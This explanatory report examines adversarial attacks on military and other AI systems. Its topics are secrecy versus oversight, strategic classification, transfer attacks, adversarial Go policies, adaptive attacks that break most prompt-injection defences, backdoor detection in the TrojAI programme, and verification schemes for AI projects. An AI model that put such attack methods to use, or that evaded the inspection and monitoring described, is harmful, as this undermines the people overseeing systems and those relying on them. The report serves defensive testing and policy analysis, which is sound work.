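International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. In 2023 its members told a group of government experts to draft the elements of an agreement, and the group was due to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a text. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia voting against, but such resolutions are not binding. A new protocol to the treaty would bind only the states that accepted it.

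The general law of war already applies. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is military, and to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. Once a drone without a radio is launched, nobody can cancel its attack. The law doesn't forbid artillery shells, which can't be recalled either, but a shell lands within a minute or so of the decision to fire. A drone that flies for hours and then picks an object at a petrol station leaves far more time for the facts to change, so the people who launch it have to be surer of what it will find.

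## Whether defence makes systems harder to inspect

People who launch a drone that nobody can recall have to rely on what they learned about its software beforehand. A court that later judges whether they were right to launch it has to rely on the same information. If the maker hides the software from everyone to keep it from the enemy, neither the people launching the drone nor the court can learn much about it.

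Hiding how a system works helps protect it from manipulation. Anyone who has a model's weights can calculate where it will go wrong, and anyone who knows a decision rule can try to satisfy it without deserving to. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites examples from public policy. In Colombia, local officials learned the eligibility rule for a social programme, and the manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget. In another study, a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16 per cent in a later survey, to look poorer.

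Explanations can also reveal how a system works. Suppose a lender's model multiplies each of six facts about an applicant by a weight and adds a constant. An outsider who sees only the scores needs seven well-chosen applications to work out the weights and the constant. If the lender explains each score by showing how much each fact affects it, one application is enough, because the explanation is the list of weights. Smitha Milli and colleagues proved in 2019 that explanations of this kind also reveal simple neural networks quickly, and that the number of queries needed doesn't grow with the number of facts the network uses. Yet European data protection law requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions.

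Secrecy therefore disadvantages the people affected and overseers. Whether it is justified depends on how much worse a system does once the opponent knows how it works.

### What an attacker gains by knowing the model

Zhang and colleagues measured this for RAND with a small image model that sorted tiny pictures from the public CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes and got 73 per cent right. The team then attacked the model, assuming five different levels of knowledge about it. At every level except the highest, the attacker had to use a transfer attack, which meant training a substitute model, altering pictures to fool it, and hoping they would also fool the real one.

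| What the attacker knew | Model's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and design | 10% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

An attacker with full knowledge of the model cut its accuracy by 65 percentage points, and an attacker with no knowledge of it cut accuracy by 55 points, to 18 per cent. Random guessing among the ten classes would score 10 per cent, so the model was almost useless in both cases. Zhang and colleagues think either result would be enough to disrupt a military user. They still advise protecting the training data and design, because an attacker without them has to collect and label its own pictures. When the team blurred the pictures used by the attacker with no knowledge, to imitate a different camera, the model's accuracy under attack rose slightly, to 20 per cent.

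This is a toy example because the model was weak even on unaltered images, the team used one simple attack, and the attacker could alter every pixel, which is much easier than fooling a camera outdoors. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating the measurement on models in use.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) ran a much larger test in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, with nine transfer attacks and 181 image models. They focused on one fact an owner might hide, whether the model has been hardened against adversarial examples. Attackers did best when their substitute model and the target were either both hardened or both unhardened.

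Matching the substitute to the target helped much more against unhardened models than against hardened ones. Against unhardened CIFAR-10 models, an unhardened substitute lowered accuracy by an average of 49 points more than the best hardened one. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the difference was 25 points. Against hardened models, even the least effective hardened substitute beat the unhardened ones, but only by 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on ImageNet.

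An owner who has hardened a model therefore loses little by admitting it. An owner who has done nothing has the most to hide, and an overseer needs to find that out. Secrecy about hardening is also easy to defeat, because an attacker who gets two attempts can use one substitute of each kind.

Fenaux and colleagues also found that earlier benchmarks had understated the damage from transfer attacks by a factor of up to 3.7, because they used only unhardened substitute models. A supplier's old test results may therefore make secrecy look more protective than it is. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) similarly found that none of the vote-reading models it tested withstood every transfer attack, even though tests in which the attacker could only query a single model had suggested greater robustness. This is a strict standard, since a model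 that misread one vote in a thousand would fail it. But the result does mean that limiting how often outsiders can query a model, a common protection for secret systems, still leaves it open to transfer attacks.

### When people adapt to a rule

An adversarial example changes how a thing looks to a model. People can also change what they do to get the answer they want from a decision rule. Computer scientists call the study of this *strategic classification*.

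In the standard version, the owner chooses a rule first. Each person then changes enough to get a favourable decision if the gain outweighs the effort or expense of changing. The owner can foresee this and choose a rule that still works after people have changed.

In an invented example, a bank's applicants repay their loans only if their credit score starts at 600 or more. Any applicant can add up to 50 points with tricks such as holding extra credit cards, and thinks a loan is worth that effort. If the bank sets its threshold at 600, applicants who start as low as 550 will reach it and default. If it announces a threshold of 650, everyone who starts at 600 or more can reach it, and nobody else can. The bank then makes no mistakes, but good customers who start below 650 have to go to the pointless trouble of raising their scores.

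Now suppose the bank keeps the threshold of 650 secret and applicants have to guess.

| What applicants believe the threshold is | What good customers below 650 do | Which good customers the bank refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 650, because the bank published it | Raise their scores to 650 | None |
| 635 | Stop at 635, or do nothing if they are already there | All those who start between 600 and 649 |
| 660 | Raise their scores to 660 if they can | Those who start between 600 and 609, who think it hopeless |

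If customers are wrong about the bank's threshold by only 15 points, the bank refuses every good customer who needed to adapt. People who adapt stop exactly at the threshold they believe in, so a small error leaves all of them short of the real one.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, analysed this problem in general. They define

price of opacity = error rate with the rule hidden − error rate with the rule published

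and give a condition under which it must be positive. In their model, everyone whose result depends on secrecy would get a yes under the published rule and gets a no under the hidden one. Some of these people deserve the no, so hiding the rule corrects a few mistakes. But it can't correct more mistakes than the published rule makes. If secrecy changes the result for more than twice as many people as the published rule gets wrong, it must therefore create more errors than it removes.

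They also tested the idea on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American lending site. They simulated the borrowers' responses and took the correct answers from the site's own risk scores. Hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few earlier decisions, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. With few examples, the bank refused about half of the qualified applicants whom a published rule would have approved. One simulated borrower would have got a loan without changing her application, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she guessed the rule wrongly, changed her application and was refused.

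The result depends on how the system's owner prepares. Ghalme and colleagues assume a bank that designs its rule for fully informed applicants and then hides it. A bank that could predict applicants' guesses about the rule could allow for them, and the study includes cases in which secrecy lowers the error rate. Complete secrecy is also rare. In Germany, volunteers pooled their data to try to work out the secret formula of the credit agency SCHUFA.

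People may also infer this year's rule from earlier ones, as university applicants do from past admission scores. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, prove that leaving people to infer each rule, rather than announcing it, can multiply the owner's mistakes. Under some conditions the factor is 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how long people remember old rules. If each earlier rule counts 90 per cent as much as the one after it, γ is 0.9 and the factor is 10. Under other conditions, the factor is the number of different starting profiles that people can make look the same. These are worst cases, and a typical owner would make fewer mistakes.

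*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) explores a middle course between publishing a decision rule and hiding it. An employer might announce that its interview will test one of two skills without saying which. Candidates who are good at both need not worry, while those who know only one must learn the other or take a chance. Hikri and Rosenfeld show that the right amount of ambiguity can make decisions more accurate than they would be if nobody adapted, but too much discourages people who deserve to be accepted. In their proposal, a regulator limits how wide the range of possible rules may be, and the announced range must always include the real one.

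Their applicants adapt only if they are certain to succeed under every announced rule. A military opponent is often less cautious. An attacker who sends 20 cheap drones is satisfied if a guess about the defender's rule works for one of them.

A larger difference is that most of the harm in these models falls on honest people who needed to know the rule. No honest party needs to know how a classifier detects enemy howitzers, so the theory gives little reason to publish its settings. If a port announced how fast leisure boats may approach before it treats them as suspicious, however, innocent crews would slow down and there would be fewer false alarms. An attacker would learn the limit too, but would have to slow down to stay under it. An assessor can therefore ask who besides the opponent adapts to the rule, and how many of them there are.

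### A test with money in Nairobi

Björkegren and colleagues measured how much is lost by publishing a rule, using real people. Working with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, they recruited 1,557 smartphone owners to install an app that recorded how they used their phones, but not what they said or wrote. The app imitated lending apps that use such data to set credit limits. At the time, about 27 per cent of Kenyan adults owed money on a digital loan.

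In some weeks the participants behaved as usual. In others, the app paid them to change one habit, for example 3 shillings for each text message. This showed the researchers which habits are easy to fake. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a revised version of the paper, reports that the number of texts people sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people they called during working hours did.

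The researchers then built two kinds of rule for guessing a trait such as income or intelligence. For the standard rule, they assumed that people's habits would stay the same. For the robust rule, they allowed for manipulation, which generally meant giving less weight to habits that are easy to fake. To guess income, for example, the standard rule subtracted about 0.4 cents for every text sent, and the robust rule subtracted about 0.1 cents.

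In the last stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it classified them as having a particular trait, such as being a high earner, whether or not they had it. It assigned the conditions at random. Some participants learned only which trait the app was looking for, while others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn for different behaviour. The table gives the typical difference between what the app paid each person and what they should have received.

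| Rule | Formula hidden | Formula published |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule raised the error by 23 per cent. If the owner switched to the robust rule and published that, the error would be 9.3 per cent higher than with the standard rule hidden, and 11 per cent higher than with the robust rule hidden. The 2020 version of the paper put the 9.3 per cent figure at about 8 per cent. These figures are rough. The 9.3 per cent has a standard error of 4.2 points, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 18 per cent.

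Secrecy worked in this experiment because people guessed badly. When they didn't know the formula, they changed their habits in the direction it rewarded in only 39 per cent of the estimates, compared with 75 per cent when they knew it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that nobody who had seen the formula for a trait later took part in the hidden condition for the same trait. The hidden condition thus shows secrecy at its best, for a week at a time and with little chance of a leak. A lender's formula has to stay secret for years, so publishing it would probably do less harm than the experiment suggests.

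Larger sums would have the opposite effect, since people would work harder to game a published rule. The researchers tried to allow for this by asking focus groups for the most effective tricks and discussing them with participants. But each formula used at most three phone habits, so that it would fit on a small screen, and these habits were poor predictors of income to begin with. A defender also can't run a trial with the opponent to find out what is easy to fake. The nearest substitutes are captured decoys and exercises in which a friendly team tries to deceive the system.

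### Unpredictable without being secret

A defender can sometimes publish a rule in full and still keep an opponent guessing. Suppose one guard has to protect two sites. An attack on the first would cost 3 if it succeeded, and an attack on the second would cost 1. The guard stops any attack on the site where he is standing. If he spends a share *p* of his time at the first site, chosen at random, the expected losses are

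attack on the first site: 3 × (1 − *p*)

attack on the second site: 1 × *p*

At *p* = 0.75, both expected losses are 0.75. If the guard always stood at the first site, the attacker would choose the second and the loss would be 1. If he divided his time equally, the attacker would choose the first, with an expected loss of 1.5. Any share other than 75 per cent raises the expected loss from one of the two attacks above 0.75. An attacker who learns that the guard uses this share gains nothing, because the expected loss is the same at either site.

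Only today's choice has to stay secret, and only until the attack. But an attacker who can watch the guard arrive will wait for the one day in four when the first site is unguarded and do damage worth 3.

An overseer can check such a policy without learning anything useful to an attacker, because past choices don't reveal future ones. The guard should spend about 75 of 100 days at the first site, and a count below 66 or above 84 would be a reason to investigate. The overseer should also check that a machine or dice made the choices, since people who try to be random tend to alternate too often.

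Cryptographers have followed a similar principle since the nineteenth century. They assume that the enemy knows how a cipher works and keep only the key secret, because a key is small and easy to replace. By this standard, a secret model is a poor key, because it takes months to replace and the opponent learns a little about it each time the defender uses it.

One defence is to approve several models and pick one at random for each picture. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that a mixture of defences can make a system more robust if the attacker doesn't know which one is in use. Picking at random still gives an auditor something fixed to approve, such as five models and the odds of using each, unlike the constantly adjusted weights that Shaneman advised.

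The models have to differ enough that one attack doesn't fool them all, and making them differ can weaken them. Zhang and colleagues studied a related defence, in which the owner keeps spare models and switches to one if an opponent steals the first. They divided the training pictures among three models. Under an attack by someone who knew nothing about them, these models got 10 to 12 per cent right, whereas a single model trained on all the pictures got 18 per cent. Dividing the pictures to prepare for a possible theft removed more than half of the benefit of keeping the model secret.

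### Whether robust models are harder to read

Some defences change the model itself. The most common is adversarial training, in which engineers train a model on altered inputs until it labels them correctly. Early research found that this made image models easier to understand.

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues at MIT, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), looked at how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter a model's output. A map of these sensitivities looks like random speckle for an ordinary model, but for an adversarially trained model it follows edges and shapes that a person would also consider important. The likely reason is that adversarial training stops the model from relying on the faint patterns that attackers exploit, which predict the label but mean nothing to people.

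A map that looks sensible may still be wrong about the model. Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that some popular methods produce nearly the same map after the model's weights are scrambled, so those maps depend more on the picture than on the model. Simple sensitivity maps did change. For a 2021 study, Harshay Shah and colleagues built pictures with a digit in one half and a meaningless pattern in the other, so they knew which half a map should highlight. Maps of ordinary models often highlighted the meaningless half, while those of adversarially trained models mostly highlighted the digit. This is better evidence of a map's accuracy than its appearance is, although the pictures were artificial.

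Suraj Srinivas and colleagues proposed in 2023 that readable maps appear when a model ignores changes that would never occur in a real picture but still responds to those that would. Other methods of making models robust had the same effect as adversarial training. They also described how a model that is too robust starts to ignore differences that matter, so more hardening does not always help the owner or the overseer.

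These studies concern image models and one kind of explanation, so they don't show that hardening a language model makes it easier to find out why it wrote a particular assessment. The hardened image models were also less accurate on ordinary pictures. In tests by Fenaux and colleagues, hardened CIFAR-10 models got 88 per cent right on average, against 94 per cent for the others, and on ImageNet the figures were 72 and 76 per cent. Liwei Song and colleagues found in 2019 that hardening also made it easier for an outsider to tell whether a particular picture had been used in training, which could matter a good deal if the pictures came from a secret source.

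Other defences do make an overseer's job harder. If ten models vote on a label, each may reach the same answer in a different way, and an auditor has to examine all ten. Scrambling the input makes inspection even harder. Zhang and colleagues found that shuffling the pixels in a way the attacker couldn't copy made attacks much less effective, but it also reduced the model's accuracy by 20 per cent. An auditor who has the shuffling key can unshuffle a sensitivity map to see which parts of the picture mattered. But shuffling destroys the local shapes that image models normally learn, so the restored map may not show anything a person would recognise.

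A buyer who can choose between these methods has a reason to prefer adversarial training if the loss of accuracy is tolerable. If a supplier offers voting or scrambling instead, the buyer should ask for an explanation of a wrong decision that was generated with the defence switched on, because an explanation generated with it off describes a different system.

### Sabotage and the pull toward secrecy

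Secrecy between states has more serious consequences. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, considers a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. They expect that no great power would let a rival win such a race, and that it would first threaten to disable the rival's project by secretly sabotaging the training of its models, by open cyberattack or by bombing its data centres. They call this stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

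This is a theory about the future, and it concerns stopping an AI project, a much larger aim than misleading a classifier. A state that fears sabotage has reason to conceal and protect its data centres, but also to be open about them, because the threat of sabotage keeps the peace only if each side can tell a dangerous project from a harmless one. The proposal therefore includes openness about what data centres are doing and clear warnings about how a conflict would escalate.

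*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that rivals won't be able to see each other's AI progress well enough for deterrence to work. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but progress may come from better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed much less computing power than American ones. Progress could also be too fast to detect in time, or spread over too many laboratories to follow. A state that expects sabotage also has good reason to release false information that makes its project look less advanced than it is.

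Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. If a state misses a dangerous project, its threat is worthless. If it mistakes a harmless one for a threat, it may start a war. The commentary's example is a stock of advanced chips that China intends for ordinary cloud computing. False alarms would be hard to avoid, because there are many harmless data centres. Suppose a state watches 40 of them and has a 2 per cent chance each year of misjudging any one. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

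1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55 per cent

if the errors are independent. Not every alarm would lead to an attack, but a state that believed it had only weeks to act might not wait for better evidence.

According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile strike, and the stand-off would become dangerously unstable. Defences that are sensible for each project could therefore remove the milder options for everyone. Weak security is still undesirable, since thieves and terrorists would exploit it too. But the danger is a reason to agree on inspection before protection makes every project impossible to see into.

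In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, because those states would see a rival's project as a danger to their survival. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that measures can be taken to stabilise the situation. If they are right about the motive, poor visibility is a reason to work on inspection rather than to dismiss the theory. But the motive alone doesn't make the situation stable, since frightened states with poor information have attacked each other before.

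The AI Frontiers commentary also raises the problem that an inspector who learns enough to judge a project may learn enough to copy it. A state can most safely show evidence such as the number of chips in a building, which reveals the least about its algorithms. It most wants to protect the evidence that would let an inspector judge the project conclusively, such as the training code.

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. The inspector compares it with a warhead already known to be real by sending neutrons through both. The owner sets the detectors beforehand so that a genuine warhead produces a uniform result and only a fake produces a visible pattern. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a comparable scheme for AI, in which chips in large data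 centres would occasionally save a record of the model they are training. The owner would later have to show an inspector a training history that matches the records, on computers that both sides trust.

Shavit's scheme would let inspectors check how a state had used its chips without taking the model away. It would work only for chips the inspectors knew about, so states would also have to track who buys them. It would also depend on training runs remaining large, because inspectors would probably look in the wrong places if a new algorithm made a dangerous model possible on a few hundred chips. At present, states therefore seem more likely to hide their systems than to adopt these proposals, mainly because a state can start hiding today, while mutual inspection needs equipment, rules and a rival's consent.

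### Informing overseers without informing opponents

Inspection is much easier inside one country, because the overseer and the owner are on the same side and the law can compel the owner to cooperate. Overseers also need different things, and few need the model's weights.

| Overseer | What they need to know | A way to provide it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | When the system fails, and how often | A classified briefing, then an exercise | Captured notes reveal the weak points |
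| Auditor | How the model behaves on cases the auditor chooses | Access on the owner's premises, on a computer with no outside connection | The owner presents a different model from the one in use |
| Court | Why the system made one particular recommendation | A sealed record, with an independent expert to interpret it | The person affected can't answer evidence they haven't seen |
| Legislature | Accidents, error rates and who approved the system | A closed report and a public summary | The summary leaves out the bad news |

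A checksum helps with the auditor's problem. The owner calculates this short code from the approved model's weights and gives it to the auditor, or publishes it, since nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. The auditor can later visit any unit, calculate the checksum of the model running there and compare the two.

Joshua Kroll and colleagues took the idea further in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), proposing that an agency commit itself to a decision rule in this way and then use a zero-knowledge proof, a way to show mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. A court could then confirm that the agency had applied the same rule to everyone without seeing the rule. Such proofs are slow for large models. In 2024, a method called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. That is quick enough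 for an auditor who checks 20 decisions a month, though too slow for a staff that works in ten-minute cycles.

The auditor should choose those decisions at random after the system has made them, so that the owner can't prepare. However fast proofs of this kind become, they can show only that the agency followed its rule, so someone still has to examine whether the rule itself is good.

A simpler option is for an agency to publish a rule after it has stopped using it, when the information is less useful to an opponent. But people learn from old rules, as Shao and colleagues assume in their model. If this year's rule differs from last year's by one number, publishing last year's reveals most of the current one. In that case, the agency should wait longer or show the old rule only to overseers.

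Every additional person who knows a secret might leak it. If each of 20 cleared reviewers has a 1 per cent chance of doing so in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 18 per cent. The assessor can compare this risk with what the opponent would gain. In RAND's toy experiment, a leak of the entire model would have cut accuracy under attack from 18 to 8 per cent, so the risk from 20 reviewers would have lowered accuracy by less than 2 points on average. A single reviewer who noticed that accuracy under attack was only 18 per cent even without a leak would have been worth far more. The calculation is different for a list of the exact decoys that a system can't recognise, because an opponent could use it the same week. An owner has good reason to show such a list to only a few people and tell the rest only its length and how quickly it is shrinking.

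## Testing and approving a defence

An owner can list only the decoys that somebody has tested, and good average results don't make up for poor testing. An average reflects how often each situation came up in the test, and an opponent can change how often it comes up in use. Suppose a detector misses one vehicle in 1,000 in ordinary traffic, and nearly all the misses involve one pattern of shadow. An opponent who discovers the pattern and can reproduce it will get a miss almost every time, even though the supplier's figure is still correct for ordinary traffic.

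### A superhuman program that loses to weak ones

The clearest experiments on this problem use the board game Go. KataGo, a free program, plays far better than any human. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position but could not see its weights. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

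The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, meaning without looking ahead. Training it took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The team then gave KataGo a fixed rule that blocked this adversary's trick, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

A second adversary, trained against the patched program, won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, enough for KataGo to play much better than the best humans. Training this adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

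Both adversaries lost to human amateurs. They beat KataGo only because they had found situations in which it makes terrible mistakes. More search helped KataGo, but with 10 million search steps per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent until shortly before its position collapsed, so the estimate gave little warning.

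A Go expert on the team learned the method from game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. By comparison, the leading professional Shin Jin-seo had a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo two games to one in 2026.

### What happened after the defenders responded

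In December 2022 KataGo's developers began to include positions from the attack in its training. The old adversary then won none of 50 games against one of the retrained versions. As a rule of thumb, no losses in *n* independent games means that the true loss rate is probably below 3/*n*, or 6 per cent here. That limit applied only to the old adversary. After further training, the adversary won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same version, even though KataGo was searching much more.

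Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was the continued retraining of KataGo by its developers. The second was nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a weakness and KataGo trained against it. The third was a new Go program that the team built around a different type of neural network, in case the old type was causing the weakness.

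| Defended program | Search steps per move | Games won by a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo retrained by its developers, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo retrained by its developers, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same program, against the same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| The same program, against a different adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
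| New program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder, as the 4 per cent shows, and they worked well against the adversaries they were built to stop. Tseng and colleagues conclude that it is easy to defend against any fixed attack, but none of their defences withstood every new attack.

Whether attack takes less computing than defence depends on what is counted. The adversary that won 81 per cent of its games used less than 5 per cent as much computing as the defended program, but the program's total includes teaching KataGo to play Go. Within the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. A defender with enough computing for that search may be able to find many weaknesses before an opponent does.

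Attacking a Go program is easier than attacking a military system in one way and harder in another. The adversaries could play as many games as they liked against an unchanging copy of their target, which few military opponents can do unless the model is public. But they could make only legal moves, while a military opponent can repaint vehicles, jam radios and overload reviewers at the same time. Later work has extended the question to other games and models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), for example, cites the Go results and examines how stable language models' judgements of chess positions are.

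### Testers who know the defence

An adaptive attack is one designed after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls such an attack a necessary part of any proposal for a defence. If the owner changes the defence after the test, the testers have to attack the new version.

The same paper recommends scoring each input by the attack that works best on it. Suppose one attack fools a model on 60 of 100 pictures, another fools it on 50, and both fool it on 20 of the same pictures. A supplier who reports only the result for the stronger attack will give the model's accuracy as 40 per cent. But an opponent can choose an attack for each picture, and together the two attacks fool the model on 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 pictures, so its accuracy against that opponent is 10 per cent.

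A test described as adaptive can still be weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke 13 published defences, nearly all of which had inventors who tried to test them adaptively. No single method worked on all 13, and the team argued that such testing can't be automated because each defence needs its own attack. Gray Swan's trained attacker has since shown that software can do much of the adapting when the target is an AI agent, and Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, introduced a test of whether language models can break image defences on their own. An assessor should assume that adapting an attack is getting easier.

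Defences for language models have a similar record. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 recent defences against prompt injection and against attempts to extract harmful answers. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

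The gap is not always so large. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on a set of defences. When the attacker could adapt, the average success rate of the strongest attack rose from 21.7 to 41.8 per cent with one small model and by 11.5 points with another. But some of the defences that looked best in the fixed test let through up to half of the adaptive attacks, so a buyer relying on that test could have chosen a poor defence.

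A limit built into a system's design can hold up better than a model's learned caution. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a system whose designers proved mathematically that untrusted text cannot authorise an action. Attackers with full information about the system never got an action authorised. The part of the defence that depended on the model's behaviour stopped 94 per cent of fixed attacks and did somewhat worse against adaptive ones. The proof covers only authorisation, so the model could still write a misleading summary.

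*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of attacker, and a buyer can ask for test results against each. The first doesn't know the defence and uses a fixed attack. The second can try an attack on the defended system, see the result and revise the attack, up to ten times in this paper. The third uses a transfer attack without changing it further. If the defence does well only against the first attacker, the results mostly reflect the benefit of keeping the defence secret.

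### Testing outdoors, in combination and with people

Laboratory tests can make a system look weaker or stronger than it will be in use. RAND's printed patches worked far less well outdoors than on a computer, while dust, rain and a tired crew can make a system perform worse than its supplier reports. The final tests should therefore use the real cameras, radios and staff, and match the distances and times of day at which the organisation will use the system.

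Testers should also make several things go wrong at once. Suppose a decoy gets past the detector 10 per cent of the time, and reviewers miss 10 per cent of those that do. Testers who check each part alone would calculate a combined failure rate of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. But if the opponent also floods the reviewers with alerts, and they miss 60 per cent of the decoys that reach them, the rate rises to 6 per cent without any change in the detector.

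Operators need testing too, because people often accept a machine's bad advice. Testers can secretly change some of the system's recommendations and record how often operators reject the wrong ones and the right ones. Some operators should do the same task without advice, to show whether the system helps.

Bad advice should also be rare in at least part of the exercise. Operators who see a planted error every few minutes will look for the next one, but after 300 correct labels in a row they may have stopped checking.

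### GARD, TrojAI and SABER

Three American programmes have tried to make this kind of testing more rigorous. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) in 2019. The programme aimed to explain why models are vulnerable, develop defences that work against many kinds of attack, and test them under realistic conditions. Its most useful public products are for testers. They include Armory, a program for running attacks and defences under the same conditions, and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in real places. GARD also supported a public toolbox of attacks and defences that IBM had started.

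IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced the TrojAI programme in 2019 to detect backdoors in AI models, and in 2022 extended it to removing them. The programme published sets of clean and poisoned models and a public leaderboard where researchers could compare their detectors.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods for detecting backdoors. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the tester has similar models for comparison. *Trigger inversion* works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It needs much more computing but did better as models grew. Neither method transferred easily between different kinds of model, such as image and language models, and nobody found a way to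 remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model.

One experiment in the report illustrates the danger of testing against a fixed opponent. Four detectors had perfectly separated clean language models from poisoned ones whose backdoors worked more than 95 per cent of the time. On models with less reliable backdoors, their performance varied widely and in the worst case was close to guessing. An attacker who gets many chances may be content with an unreliable backdoor. The test used only 12 models, and the weakness isn't universal, since the detectors lost little accuracy in an earlier round with a different language task.

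Models can also develop something like a backdoor by accident. If nearly all the cows in a model's training images are on grass, the model may rely on the grass to identify cows, and an opponent can exploit that shortcut without having planted it. The model therefore needs testing even if its supply chain is clean.

Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations combine several safeguards and set up a dedicated red team, a group of testers who play the opponent. They are most pessimistic about large language models, for which they consider traditional detection methods obsolete.

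DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is meant to move testing out of the laboratory. DARPA wants to build a model red team for military AI, and says that attacks such as poisoning and adversarial patches "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". According to its announcement, programme manager Nathaniel Bastian is particularly interested in how an opponent might combine attacks. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reports that SABER will last about two years and cover uncrewed ground and air vehicles.

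DARPA says in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a set of answers for bidders, that the red team will receive details of the vehicles when the programme starts and again as it plans exercises. This gives the team the knowledge it needs to adapt. The public documents describe SABER's plans, not its findings, so an assessor can use its approach but can't yet cite it as evidence that any defence works.

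### What the law permits

The laws of war generally allow a side to deceive an opponent's AI. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions permits ruses such as camouflage, false information and decoys like dummy howitzers. It prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy through perfidy, which means pretending to have legal protection to betray the enemy's trust. Soldiers who pose as civilians to get close and open fire commit perfidy, and misusing the red cross emblem is unlawful in itself. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts many of these rules as customary law.

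The law is less clear when only a machine is deceived. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Jonathan Kwik (2024) imagines soldiers whose sunglasses make a poisoned model label them as civilians. He leans towards thinking this isn't perfidy, because the rule protects human trust, which a model doesn't have. He thinks the case for perfidy is stronger if the false label leads a human operator to cancel a strike. No treaty settles the point, and his answer has the awkward result that the same trick could become unlawful because the opponent had kept a person in charge.

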